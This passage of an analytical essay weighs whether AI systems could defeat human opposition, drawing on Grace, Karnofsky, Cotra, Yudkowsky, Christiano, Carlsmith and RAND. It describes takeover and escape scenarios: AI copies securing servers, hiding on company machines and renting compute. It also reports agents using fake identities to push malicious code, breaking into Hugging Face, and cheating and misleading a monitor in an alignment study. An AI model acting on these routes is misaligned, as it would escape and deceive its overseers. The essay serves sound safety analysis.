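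Other contests have been less one-sided. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a tournament-style study by Balassone and others in which language models attacked and defended at the same time. It found no statistically significant difference in how well the two sides performed, although a small number of matches could hide a real difference. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tests trained defensive programs, and five people experienced in reading computer logs, against an automated attacker called Lore. Such experiments help companies choose a defender, but because Lore is not a leading language model, they don't show how well such a model would cope with defenders hunting for it.

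AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent meeting resistance outside a simulation. In test runs in July 2026, the agent used fake online identities to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer, who had not been warned about the test, refused. AISI adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier. The agents that broke into Hugging Face that same month did get past a real company's defences.

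### How much of the evidence includes an opponent?

Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's security index, but its lead is mostly in overcoming obstacles rather than opponents who react. Only one of the index's tests is explicitly about defence, and in it a model reads reports about past threats and writes rules for detecting them, so it doesn't face a live attacker. Epoch AI's descriptions of the other tests don't mention a defender who reacts to what the model does. Some tests keep a program's standard protections switched on, but others switch them off.

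Nearly all the measurements of dangerous skill described so far, in computer security and elsewhere, come from situations in which nobody was trying to make the system fail. Nobody interfered when systems answered questions about dangerous biology, or when beginners grew cells in the laboratory trial. The phone agents had to deal with tempting buttons, but nobody moved the buttons in response to what the agents did. Hackenburg's listeners may have been unconvinced, but none worked against the system.

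How much the lack of defenders in these tests matters depends on the harm. Many real networks have nobody watching them, and the undefended ranges are fairly direct evidence of what an AI could do against those. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access. Its scores kept rising with more computing power, up to the limit AISI set, so they may understate what it could do on such networks.

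The same scores measure only some of the skills a system would need to achieve a goal that alert people would resist, such as keeping the reserve from its owners. The owners could get better evidence by giving a copy of the system a mock bank account, instructing it to hold on to the money, and asking their accountant to get the money back.

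## How much of a system's success depends on people's cooperation?

To run such a test, somebody would have to open the mock account and give the copy its password. People give the real purchasing system far more help. The bank processes its payments, suppliers answer its emails, directors explain what they meant, and the accountant corrects its mistakes. A developer keeps the software working, and a power company supplies the electricity. The system's record shows how well it does with this help. If it tried to keep the reserve, some of these people would stop helping, and what it could still do would depend on which ones stopped.

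### A genius in the Stone Age

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) argues that human power depends heavily on shared knowledge and cooperation, not just on individual intelligence. Grace disputes an argument often made by writers who warn about AI, that people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so something more intelligent would dominate people. She compares a Stone Age genius with an American of average intelligence today. The genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while the American can order drinks from across the ocean. Intelligence probably produced much of this difference, but mainly the intelligence of the people who lived in between and passed on what they had learned. The American can also use banks and instant messages to work with strangers, while the genius had only an occasional meeting of several tribes.

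On this account, an AI only as clever as one person would achieve very little alone. To do more, it needs what modern people get from their society, including information. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing what humanity has written down and at coordinating. She concedes that this may put them in a stronger position than the usual story about individual intelligence suggests. But some knowledge isn't written down. People pick up habits from one another, and a factory's owner can use its designers' ideas without understanding them.

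A system's success also depends on what people permit it to do. A person's power varies enormously with whether others employ, pay, listen to or elect them. People may choose to give AI systems few such opportunities, and may keep what the systems earn. When the purchasing system gets a $10,000 discount, the company keeps the money, so the system builds up no wealth of its own even after many good bargains. Grace allows that a system could still gain a little influence while doing its work, for example by writing advertisements that also served its own goals.

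She also points out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. A system somewhat cleverer than any one scientist might speed up a project of that size, but she sees no reason to expect it to outdo whole societies at making technology.

### What is extra intelligence worth?

Intelligence is one advantage among several, and Grace knows of no reason why it should eventually outweigh money, allies, social standing or a reputation for honesty. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elected politicians are only slightly more intelligent than the people who vote for them.

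Grace argues that people differ enough in ability for comparisons between them to be informative. The best chess players are rated about 2,000 points above the worst, which by Elo's formula means they would win practically every game. The cleverest people have a far smaller advantage in the economy.

Her elephant example adds little, because she herself says shared knowledge matters more than brains, and elephants have no access to written knowledge. The earnings figure is more relevant, since it compares people with broadly similar rights and tools. But a salary is what others agree to pay for approved work, so it is weak evidence about what a very clever person could take from people who resisted.

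Grace also notes that some tasks leave little room for improvement. Nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, and more intelligence may not make it possible to forecast the weather much further ahead. The purchasing system can't keep finding cheaper paper forever. Contests are different, she says, because a contestant only needs to be better than the opponent. So the owners can't assume that the system will reach a limit on how well it can outwit them.

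Her last comparison is with companies, which pursue goals, seek power and do things far beyond any one person, yet people mostly keep them under control. This may be partly because a company acts through its employees, who can refuse, resign or call the police. The precedent is reassuring only while the employees are people. A company that replaces its purchasing staff with an AI system also loses the clerk who might have refused to send a suspicious payment.

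### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without becoming rivals to the people who used them. They call intelligence a "slippery" concept, in a passage Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes on his blog, and replace it with capability and power, which correspond roughly to competence and capacity. People became powerful through their tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another tool. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI.

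*Least privilege* is a method of control that gives a system only the permissions its task requires. A purchasing system needs sales figures to forecast demand, but it doesn't need access to the bank. When it pays invoices, it needs bank access but could do without the power to add new payees.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that institutions and regulations slow the use of AI where mistakes would be serious, so adoption there lags decades behind what is technically possible. That would give people time to decide what access to grant. But the argument doesn't cover jobs that aren't safety-critical, such as buying paper, and a director can give an AI a bank password for that job in an afternoon.

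The distinction between capability and power leaves open how easily a skilled system could gain control that nobody had offered. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used their skill to enter computers they had no permission to access. Refusing access therefore protects people only as well as the security measures that enforce the refusal, which for a company's computers are software.

### Three hundred million copies

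Grace thinks much depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total. If together they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably could not take over the world, but if they matched a million modern civilisations, they probably could. Holden Karnofsky tried to quantify this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes that AI systems have for some reason set out together to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could do it without being cleverer than people.

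Karnofsky imagines the first AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so once training ends, the developer can use the same hardware to run many copies. He takes his figures from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, with a few adjustments.

1. Training the system takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations.
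2. Running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time.
4. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the training computation would pay for roughly 300 million copies working for a year each.

The world has about five billion people of working age, so this would add about 6% to the workforce. The copies would also outnumber the United States armed forces by more than 100 to 1. Karnofsky expects their number to grow, because they could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently.

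The estimated number of copies depends entirely on the ratio of two uncertain numbers, the computing used to train the system and the computing needed to run each copy. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Using her figure with the same amount of training computing would give about 32 million copies, though Karnofsky says that adopting all her central assumptions would raise the total, since training would then take more computing too.

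Current language models allow a rough check. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per adjustable setting for each token of text, and generating a token takes about two per setting. The computation used for training could therefore generate about three times as many tokens as the model trained on, whatever the model's size. Suppose a model trains on ten trillion tokens, and a working copy produces 50 tokens per second without a break. The training computation would then be enough to generate 30 trillion tokens, which is what about 19,000 copies would produce in a year.

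That is some 16,000 times fewer than Karnofsky's figure, but both the count and the comparison need care.

- Developers now spend a lot of computing on having models practise tasks. If this made the whole of training ten times as expensive without making the model any larger, the number of copies would also rise tenfold.
- The count is in copy-years. If training took three months, the same hardware could run 76,000 copies at once.
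- A copy producing 50 tokens per second writes about sixty times as fast as the debaters in Hackenburg's experiments. Matching the output of 19,000 copies would take over a million people typing day and night. However, models write out much of their reasoning, which people do silently.
- Chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than in training, and agents must also read long files, so the real number would be lower.

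The check supports Karnofsky's premise that running a model takes little compute compared with creating it. It doesn't refute him, because he was describing a future system with a vast training budget. But his conclusion about humanity requires hundreds of millions of copies, and the way developers train current models doesn't guarantee that many.

Karnofsky also imagines AI copies that can each do any remote job, which today's can't. Extra copies of a less reliable system would help less than extra people, because they would tend to share its blind spots. He also assumes that the copies work together. The Hugging Face incident makes this easier to believe, since hundreds of agents took part, but they attacked one company over a few days, while Karnofsky's copies would run a secret economy for years.

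### Whose computers would they run on?

The copies in the estimate would first run on their developer's hardware. Karnofsky is not very reassured by the fact that people could unplug it. He expects the AIs to behave well while companies spread them through the economy, and then to secure property and servers that nobody would shut down. They might recruit people to rent these for them, or hide their activity on a company's own machines. He describes these possibilities as speculative.

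To support the general point, he compares the AIs to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming, but the people in the comparison have power stations, factories and computers that nobody on Earth can switch off. The AIs would have to get these from the people they were trying to defeat, at least at first. The comparison shows that a large, skilled population would be dangerous if it had a secure base, but it doesn't explain how AIs would acquire one.

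Karnofsky also argues that running only a few AIs might be no safer. Computing power would be available to rent everywhere, so a single escaped system could earn money, rent servers and copy itself with little competition. If so, keeping the number of copies small would not be enough to protect people. They would also need security that stops the first copy from escaping, and they would have to make it hard to rent large amounts of computing power anonymously.

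### A stronger system for every lock

Another reply to Grace is that AI systems will keep improving. Even if society could defeat a system slightly cleverer than a person, developers will build stronger ones, because people want cures for diseases and other things that weaker systems cannot deliver. Competition will also increase demand for stronger systems. Once suppliers use AI to bargain, the company will need a better system just to get the prices it got before. On this view, some future system will be strong enough to overcome whatever safeguards people have.

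This reply works well against anyone who infers that later systems will be harmless because present ones are weak. It is less convincing as a prediction, because it assumes that safeguards stay the same while systems improve. Even if a skilled enough system could defeat any given safeguard, people can replace their safeguards in the meantime, with help from AI tools of their own. There may never be a system that can defeat all the safeguards it faces at the time. Whether there will be depends on whether systems improve faster than safeguards, and the reply by itself gives no reason to think they will.

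Some locks also require something other than skill with software, such as a physical key that a director carries. The system would have to persuade her, deceive her or find another way to the money.

### Access that comes with the job

A more immediate weakness of the argument that people can refuse access is that they have good reasons to grant it. A purchasing system that must ask before every payment saves little labour. After a few months without mistakes, the owners are likely to raise its spending limit, and after a year they may stop reading its reports. By the time they object to something it does, they may already have given it most of the access they could have refused.

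Karnofsky expects the same thing to happen throughout the economy. Because AI is profitable, people would do most of the work of making it numerous and powerful, and might put it in charge of business decisions, vehicles and even weapons. Cotra describes the extreme of this process, where every country relies wholly on an automated military. She writes that taking over would then be trivial for the AI systems if they wanted to, because people would already have handed over the means of resisting.

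AI may gain physical access in a similar way. RAND, an American research organisation, warns in a paper on robotics that a software update could turn millions of robots into bodies for hostile AI. It also expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings, and says existing security practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly.

An AI that does approved work well earns people's trust, and they give it access. That access can make a harmful goal easy to achieve, even if the AI's skills at approved work don't transfer to harmful work. For example, a mediocre system with sole control of a bank account may be more able to take the money than a brilliant system without the password.

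But the middle step is a human decision, and people can decide otherwise. Grace points out that AI systems have a serious disadvantage as employees, because nobody understands them well enough to be sure what they value. Where trust matters, employers may prefer people with simpler tools, even if they perform somewhat worse. A system's good record tends to make employers less cautious, but it is poor evidence of what the system would do with money it wanted to keep.

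### Who would replace the broken parts?

Even a system that had escaped its owners' control would need electricity, cooling and spare parts. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report by a team of three at RAND, examined whether AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. After examining several kinds of catastrophe, they concluded that it would be immensely hard for an AI to kill everyone, but they could not rule it out.

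According to Vermeer, an AI would have to adopt human extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose for long enough, and be able to carry on without people. The last three requirements concern capacity rather than inclination, and each depends on what people do for the system or on its ability to manage without them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) likewise reports that AI could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make the decisions.

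The ability to operate without people matters because some people would survive the first disaster, and the AI would have to keep acting against them after the power stations, repair crews and chip factories had stopped working. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) treats this ability as a separate milestone, reached when a population of AIs could survive and grow indefinitely with no humans. Nobody has built such AIs, so forecasts of when they might exist are personal judgements. Cotra thinks it plausible within five to ten years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she called it more likely than not within ten years, and Lee thought that unlikely.

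Cotra calls self-sufficiency a late milestone and suggests looking at weaker ones. These depend on how many people it would take to keep a given number of AIs running, and on whether those people would have to be experts or could be anyone able to do physical work by following the AIs' instructions. If instructions were enough, almost any willing person could replace a skilled engineer who refused to help.

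An AI's dependence on people therefore protects humanity better against extinction than against losing control. Kings depended on farmers and blacksmiths but still ruled them. An AI seeking control could leave its maintainers alive and pay them. Most of them would not need to be on its side, since a power company supplies whoever pays the bill without asking what the electricity is for.

A small harmful goal may need no maintenance. The purchasing system needs working hardware only until the reserve is out of the owners' reach, and a well-kept server can easily run that long without anyone touching it.

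### The company before and after the objection

Until the owners object, the system benefits from everything in the first column of the table below. The times are rough guesses for a small company using a model that runs on its developer's computers.

| What people give the system | How they take it back | How long it takes | What the system could secure beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the bank account | A director has the bank remove the system as a user | Hours, or days over a holiday | Payments already sent, and debts under signed contracts |
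| Passwords to company computers | An administrator changes them | An hour if the owners kept an administrator's account, much longer if they did not | Accounts that appear on nobody's list |
| Computing power | The owners cancel the service, or the developer cuts it off | Minutes | Little, unless it can get the model's files and run them elsewhere |
| Suppliers' trust | The owners write to every supplier | Days or weeks | Long contracts in the company's name |
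| Help from staff | The owners tell staff to stop following its instructions | The same day, if staff believe them | Employees who rely on it or take its side |
| Knowledge of the business | Nobody can take it back while the system runs | – | All of it |

The fastest remedy is also the most complete. Without computing power the system can do nothing further, whatever passwords it has. But switching it off does not recall a payment or cancel a contract, so the damage depends on what it did before then. If it can send at most *r* dollars a day without a second signature, the owners take *t*₁ days to notice, and they need *t*₂ more to cut it off, they can lose up to

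*r* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂).

If a system has a limit of $50,000 a day and people take ten days to notice a problem and one day to act, $550,000 of a $2 million reserve is at risk. An instant off switch would reduce that only to $500,000, while noticing within two days would reduce it to $150,000. If the system can raise its own limit, the whole reserve is at risk from the first day.

Noticing is likely to be the slow part at a larger scale too. According to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, governments have no common framework for analysing or responding to a loss of control over AI. Detection relies on tests before release and monitoring by developers, with little independent checking. Models may also behave differently during tests.

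The owners may also hesitate to use the switch. Suppose the purchasing staff left years ago, and nobody remembers which suppliers are reliable. Switching the system off would cost $600,000 in lost sales and temporary help. If the owners consider only the money, they should switch it off when they think the chance that it is about to take the $2 million is above 600,000/2,000,000, or 30%. If they think the chance is lower, they would do better to leave it running. The system would be partly safe from them without having resisted anyone, because it had been useful for so long.

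The owners can lower that threshold in advance. If they keep one clerk in practice and an up-to-date list of suppliers, a shutdown might cost only $100,000, and a 5% suspicion would justify it. They also decide when the system learns that they object. They can ring the bank and change the passwords before announcing that they are spending the reserve, but they lose this advantage if they discuss the plan in an inbox that the system reads.

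## Does useful work become possible before systems can defeat opposition?

The purchasing system's owners could plan ahead because the system was still too weak to stop them from switching it off. According to the fourth step of the argument, people won't have useful systems that are this weak. AI systems become more skilled every year, so this step depends on whether they reach *u*, the level of skill at which they are worth running, before *d*, the level at which they could defeat opposition.

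Companies got useful work out of purchasing software long before any of it could have overcome a clerk's opposition. But writers who worry about the fate of humanity have more demanding work in mind. They ask whether AI can, before it is dangerous itself, help protect people from dangerous systems that somebody may build.

### Stopping everyone else

In the list that MIRI published, Yudkowsky accepts that people can make safe things. He remarks that a sponge is very safe, but owning one won't stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He therefore thinks the first group with a sufficiently powerful AI must use it for a *pivotal act*, an action large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning every GPU, the type of chip that most AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this, and chose it because it would take a system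 only slightly more powerful than a pivotal act requires.

He then argues, in items 7 and 9, that no weak system could perform such an act.

1. Once one group can build an AI capable of destroying the world, others will follow. Yudkowsky suggests five more within two years.
2. One of them will go ahead unless somebody stops them all.
3. People can't do this unaided, because the other groups would resist and are about as capable as whoever is trying to stop them.
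4. They would therefore need an AI that can work out things they are nowhere near working out themselves.
5. Such an AI is not safe through weakness. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its builders actively maintain the properties that keep it stable.

The conclusion follows almost from the definition of the task. Stopping every rival means overcoming people who resist, so a system that can do it by its own power has already reached *d*. Yudkowsky doesn't need item 8, about red and blue cars, for this, but he needs the claim that one overwhelming act is the only kind of help that counts.

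If governments did the stopping and an AI only helped them check that everyone complied, the AI could be much weaker. Yudkowsky doubts that any such use would be enough. The job would have to be easy enough for a weak system but too hard for people today, and he says nobody has named such a job.

### Many smaller contributions

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks well-behaved AI systems could reduce the danger without any single decisive contribution, by advancing alignment research, convincingly demonstrating what misaligned AI could do, and taking up opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise use to grow.

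Christiano also objects to a pivotal act on political grounds. A laboratory powerful enough to restrict the world's supply of computers could also dictate a new world order, so existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly governments would respond and how hard it would be for a developer to take over in secret. If governments would respond as strongly to an AI acting alone, *d* is higher than Yudkowsky supposes.

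Christiano expects AI systems to make small contributions to research, by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes, well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, he expects them to greatly speed up alignment research too. He also argues that developers constantly train systems to do impressive things, so a system that can design molecular machines will have had predecessors that did something slightly less impressive. In response to Yudkowsky's point that nobody can practise building nanotechnology a million times, he says systems could practise small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects.

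He nonetheless thinks powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He expects little time between weak systems and very strong ones, and thinks AI could go from doing a tiny share of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years. He also grants that help from AI doesn't eliminate the alignment problem, since AI assistants may also fail at a problem that human researchers can't solve.

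### The wrong threshold first

Gradual progress is an important part of Christiano's view, but it doesn't by itself ensure that useful systems arrive before systems that can defeat opposition. If skill rises smoothly, people will be able to study systems just below *d*, but those systems won't necessarily be useful.

Suppose that, on a 100-point scale of skill, a system needs 70 to speed up alignment research substantially but only 60 to defeat opposition. A system at 55 would be harmless but little help, while one at 65 would be dangerous and still little help. Slower progress would give people more time at every level, but systems would still reach 60 before 70.

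Christiano therefore needs to claim that helping with research is an easier task than overpowering people. There is good reason to believe this. A research assistant that has one good idea in ten is useful, because its colleagues can discard the other nine. An attempt to seize power with the same success rate would probably fail and alert everyone.

There are also reasons to doubt that useful work becomes possible first. An attacker may need only one way in, but a method for making AI safe has to work in every situation that matters. If alignment requires an insight that the best human researchers have missed, an assistant with many modest ideas may miss it too. Attacks on networks and public opinion, by contrast, mostly use methods that people already understand.

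### Useful but not yet able to take over

In *AI for AI safety* (March 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the range of skill that Christiano is hoping for the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". Systems in this range are capable enough to radically improve people's ability to develop AI safely, judge how risky it is and hold back when necessary. But given the precautions people have taken, none of the systems' options for disempowering humanity has more than a trivial chance of success.

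The second condition depends on precautions, so people can widen the range by improving them, without changing the systems. Carlsmith's examples include more secure software, better monitoring for AI systems that have escaped control, and tools that detect manipulation. AI could do much of this work, so systems within the range could help widen it.

Several things can narrow the range or keep people from using it. Systems may improve so fast that they pass through it before anyone gets much done. People may fail to get the useful work out of capable systems, or may use them for more profitable things. The skills that speed up ordinary AI research may arrive well before those that speed up safety research. The range also may not exist. Carlsmith illustrates that view by drawing the two thresholds in the same place, and notes that the dangerous one could even come first.

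Each kind of work also has its own *u*. Helping governments negotiate may take less skill than alignment research. If so, AI could help people agree on a slowdown before it could help much with the research that the slowdown was meant to allow time for.

If people can slow AI development only for a limited time, Carlsmith sees a case, though not a conclusive one, for doing so inside the range, where each month brings the most help. Slowing down early might make it easier to do so again later, because people would have practised cooperating. He also says that developers who race towards danger while promising to slow down at the last second deserve scepticism. Beyond the range, the systems could take over if they chose to, so people would have to rely on the systems' inclinations.

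Carlsmith calls the sum of many small improvements a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". This answers Yudkowsky only if the improvements add up soon enough. Many modest contributions to computer security do not prevent a reckless laboratory from training a dangerous system, though they may make that system much easier to stop.

### A threshold that moves

Grace calls human-level capability a moving target. An AI agent that made art in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps barely faster than a 2022 artist using AI tools. If people always have tools as good as the agents they face, *d* rises with the agents' skill.

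Grace acknowledges that agents may keep some advantages over people using tools. Some skills might not be available as a tool, and an agent can make every small choice with the final goal in view. It can also use its abilities more smoothly than a person can use a tool. Someone quick at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but has no real advantage in a large financial decision, where anyone would use a calculator. Agents might therefore have the largest advantage when people have little time to respond. The purchasing system would do better in a struggle over passwords on a Saturday night than in a lawsuit that gave the owners months to consult their own AI.

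Tools protect people only if people can trust them. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives Anthropic's figures on monitoring its own agents. In August 2026, one automatic monitor checked more than a billion decisions before the agents carried them out and blocked about 0.002% of them, or more than 20,000. A second monitor examines finished work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. No human staff could read a billion decisions, so the tools extend what Anthropic can supervise. But they also determine which cases the staff see, so if a monitor has the same blind spots as the agents, the cases that matter most will never reach a reviewer.

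Defenders also have to install their tools in time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners so that they could repair software before attackers had anything comparable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #193* reports that by early November GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, had been able to compromise Firefox. For this task, the defenders' head start seems to have lasted about seven months. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that in December several United States agencies and large technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, codes designed to withstand quantum computers. These codes already exist, but they protect only systems where someone has installed them.

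### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

By 2026 AI was doing a large part of the work of developing AI. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it added a measure of how far AI had automated its research. It listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had automated it.

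The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. IT之家 reports that Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it with full autonomy. The figures come from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Claude did the rating.

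METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published an independent estimate in November. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers still direct the work and use the models mainly as assistants.

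Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up. The benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its case. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal, saying the details could show other developers how to go faster.

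Anthropic's staff estimate that its best internal model makes them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This is compatible with the much lower figure of 1.9. If half of a project goes 12 times as fast and the other half doesn't speed up, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

METR's estimate is close to the doubling that Christiano used as his marker, so his prediction is ready for testing. It also affects how long any useful range would last. Suppose that systems have just reached *u*, that *d* is 20 points higher, that skill rises by *v* points a year, and that defenders raise *d* by *w* points a year. The systems will stay in the range for

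20 / (*v* − *w*) years,

or for good if *w* is at least as large as *v*. The numbers in the table are invented, except that the faster rate is 1.9 times the slower one.

| Yearly rise in skill (*v*) | Yearly rise in *d* (*w*) | Years in the range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 19 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 19 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 19 | 9.5 | 2.1 |

People lose much less time to faster progress if AI speeds up their defences by the same factor. If only the developers of stronger systems benefit from the speedup, a four-year range shrinks to less than a year and a half.

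Christiano also hoped that a convincing demonstration of the danger would help. The break-ins of 2026 did lead Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to call for a slowdown, and several rival labs supported him. The head of Nvidia and the President of the United States disagreed. METR measured Anthropic's acceleration during the same months.

### Ten failures and five automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI can do alignment research. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, power seeking, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct the misbehaviour in a small open-weight model, with roughly two to seven billion parameters,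 by training it further.

1. Four other agents first surveyed the published methods.
2. Each of the five agents proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it could not adjust the explanation afterwards.
3. A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the answers of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result.
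5. The agents shared their scores and code and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

Every kind of misbehaviour had three to five tests. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

*c* = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

where 1 is a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a *geometric mean*, which multiplies *n* values and takes the *n*th root. A method with 90%, 90% and 10% would have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of only 43%, and one that left any test unimproved would get zero. This pushed the agents to change the model's behaviour in general. A method also failed if it made the model measurably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

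For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the agents' top method improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the misbehaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods. They covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair contest, because the researchers got no results to learn from, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. However, giving new agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, and an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

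Another experiment is closer to what Carlsmith has in mind, because the weaker system worked on the stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had already received some alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an audit of all ten problems. The released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

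These results support Christiano on the lower threshold. AI systems that people still freely train, monitor and replace can do the kind of alignment work that laboratories pay for. Yudkowsky could accept this, since nothing in the study would prevent another laboratory from building a dangerous system.

### Work that nobody can score

Anthropic announced the study as *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), but the paper's own title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. This limit matters because the agents succeeded by trying hundreds of methods against a score. A problem that nobody has discovered has no score, and one that appears only after days of independent work would make each attempt very slow. Chen and colleagues name both as ways automated alignment could fail, and say that slow attempts could make alignment improve more slowly than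 capability.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes running experiments from working out what they should measure. He considers running experiments the most obvious fit for current AI. He groups designing tests with conceptual work because it takes judgement about what researchers are aiming for. In the August study, people had already done that design work.

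If AI can speed up only some kinds of research, alignment research could fall behind capability research even with excellent AI assistants. Suppose that half of capability research consists of tasks with a clear score, but only a quarter of alignment research does, and that AI makes such tasks 12 times as fast. Capability research would then be about 1.8 times as fast overall, and alignment research about 1.3 times.

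Unscored work can also go wrong without anyone noticing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents doing the research have no hidden aims. Someone has to judge from test results how a system would behave in situations too risky to try, and human judgement on such questions is often wrong in systematic ways. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers overlook.

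They also warn about adding up evidence that isn't independent. If five tests would each miss a dangerous system 20% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If copies of one model designed all five tests and share a wrong assumption, the chance that all five miss it could be as high as 20%. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but here the later experiment may be the release of the system.

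One small part of the study shows agents working against people who were trying to constrain them. Chen and colleagues caught an agent cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, but some disguised forbidden training data or tried to mislead the monitor. None of the disguised attempts reached the top three. But the figures exclude any cheating that nobody caught, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

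For the same reason, a long record of useful research is weak evidence about *d*. If Claude could defeat Anthropic's staff but had no inclination to, it would have left the same record. Its successes show that it has passed *u* for certain tasks. To learn about *d*, people need contested tests like the one with the mock bank account.

Those tests may be urgent. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic warned in an amended filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Mowshowitz writes in a later issue, *AI #195*, that Christiano warned on a podcast that AI systems able to overthrow governments might arrive within a year if trends continue. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano did not promise a long interval between useful systems and dangerous ones.
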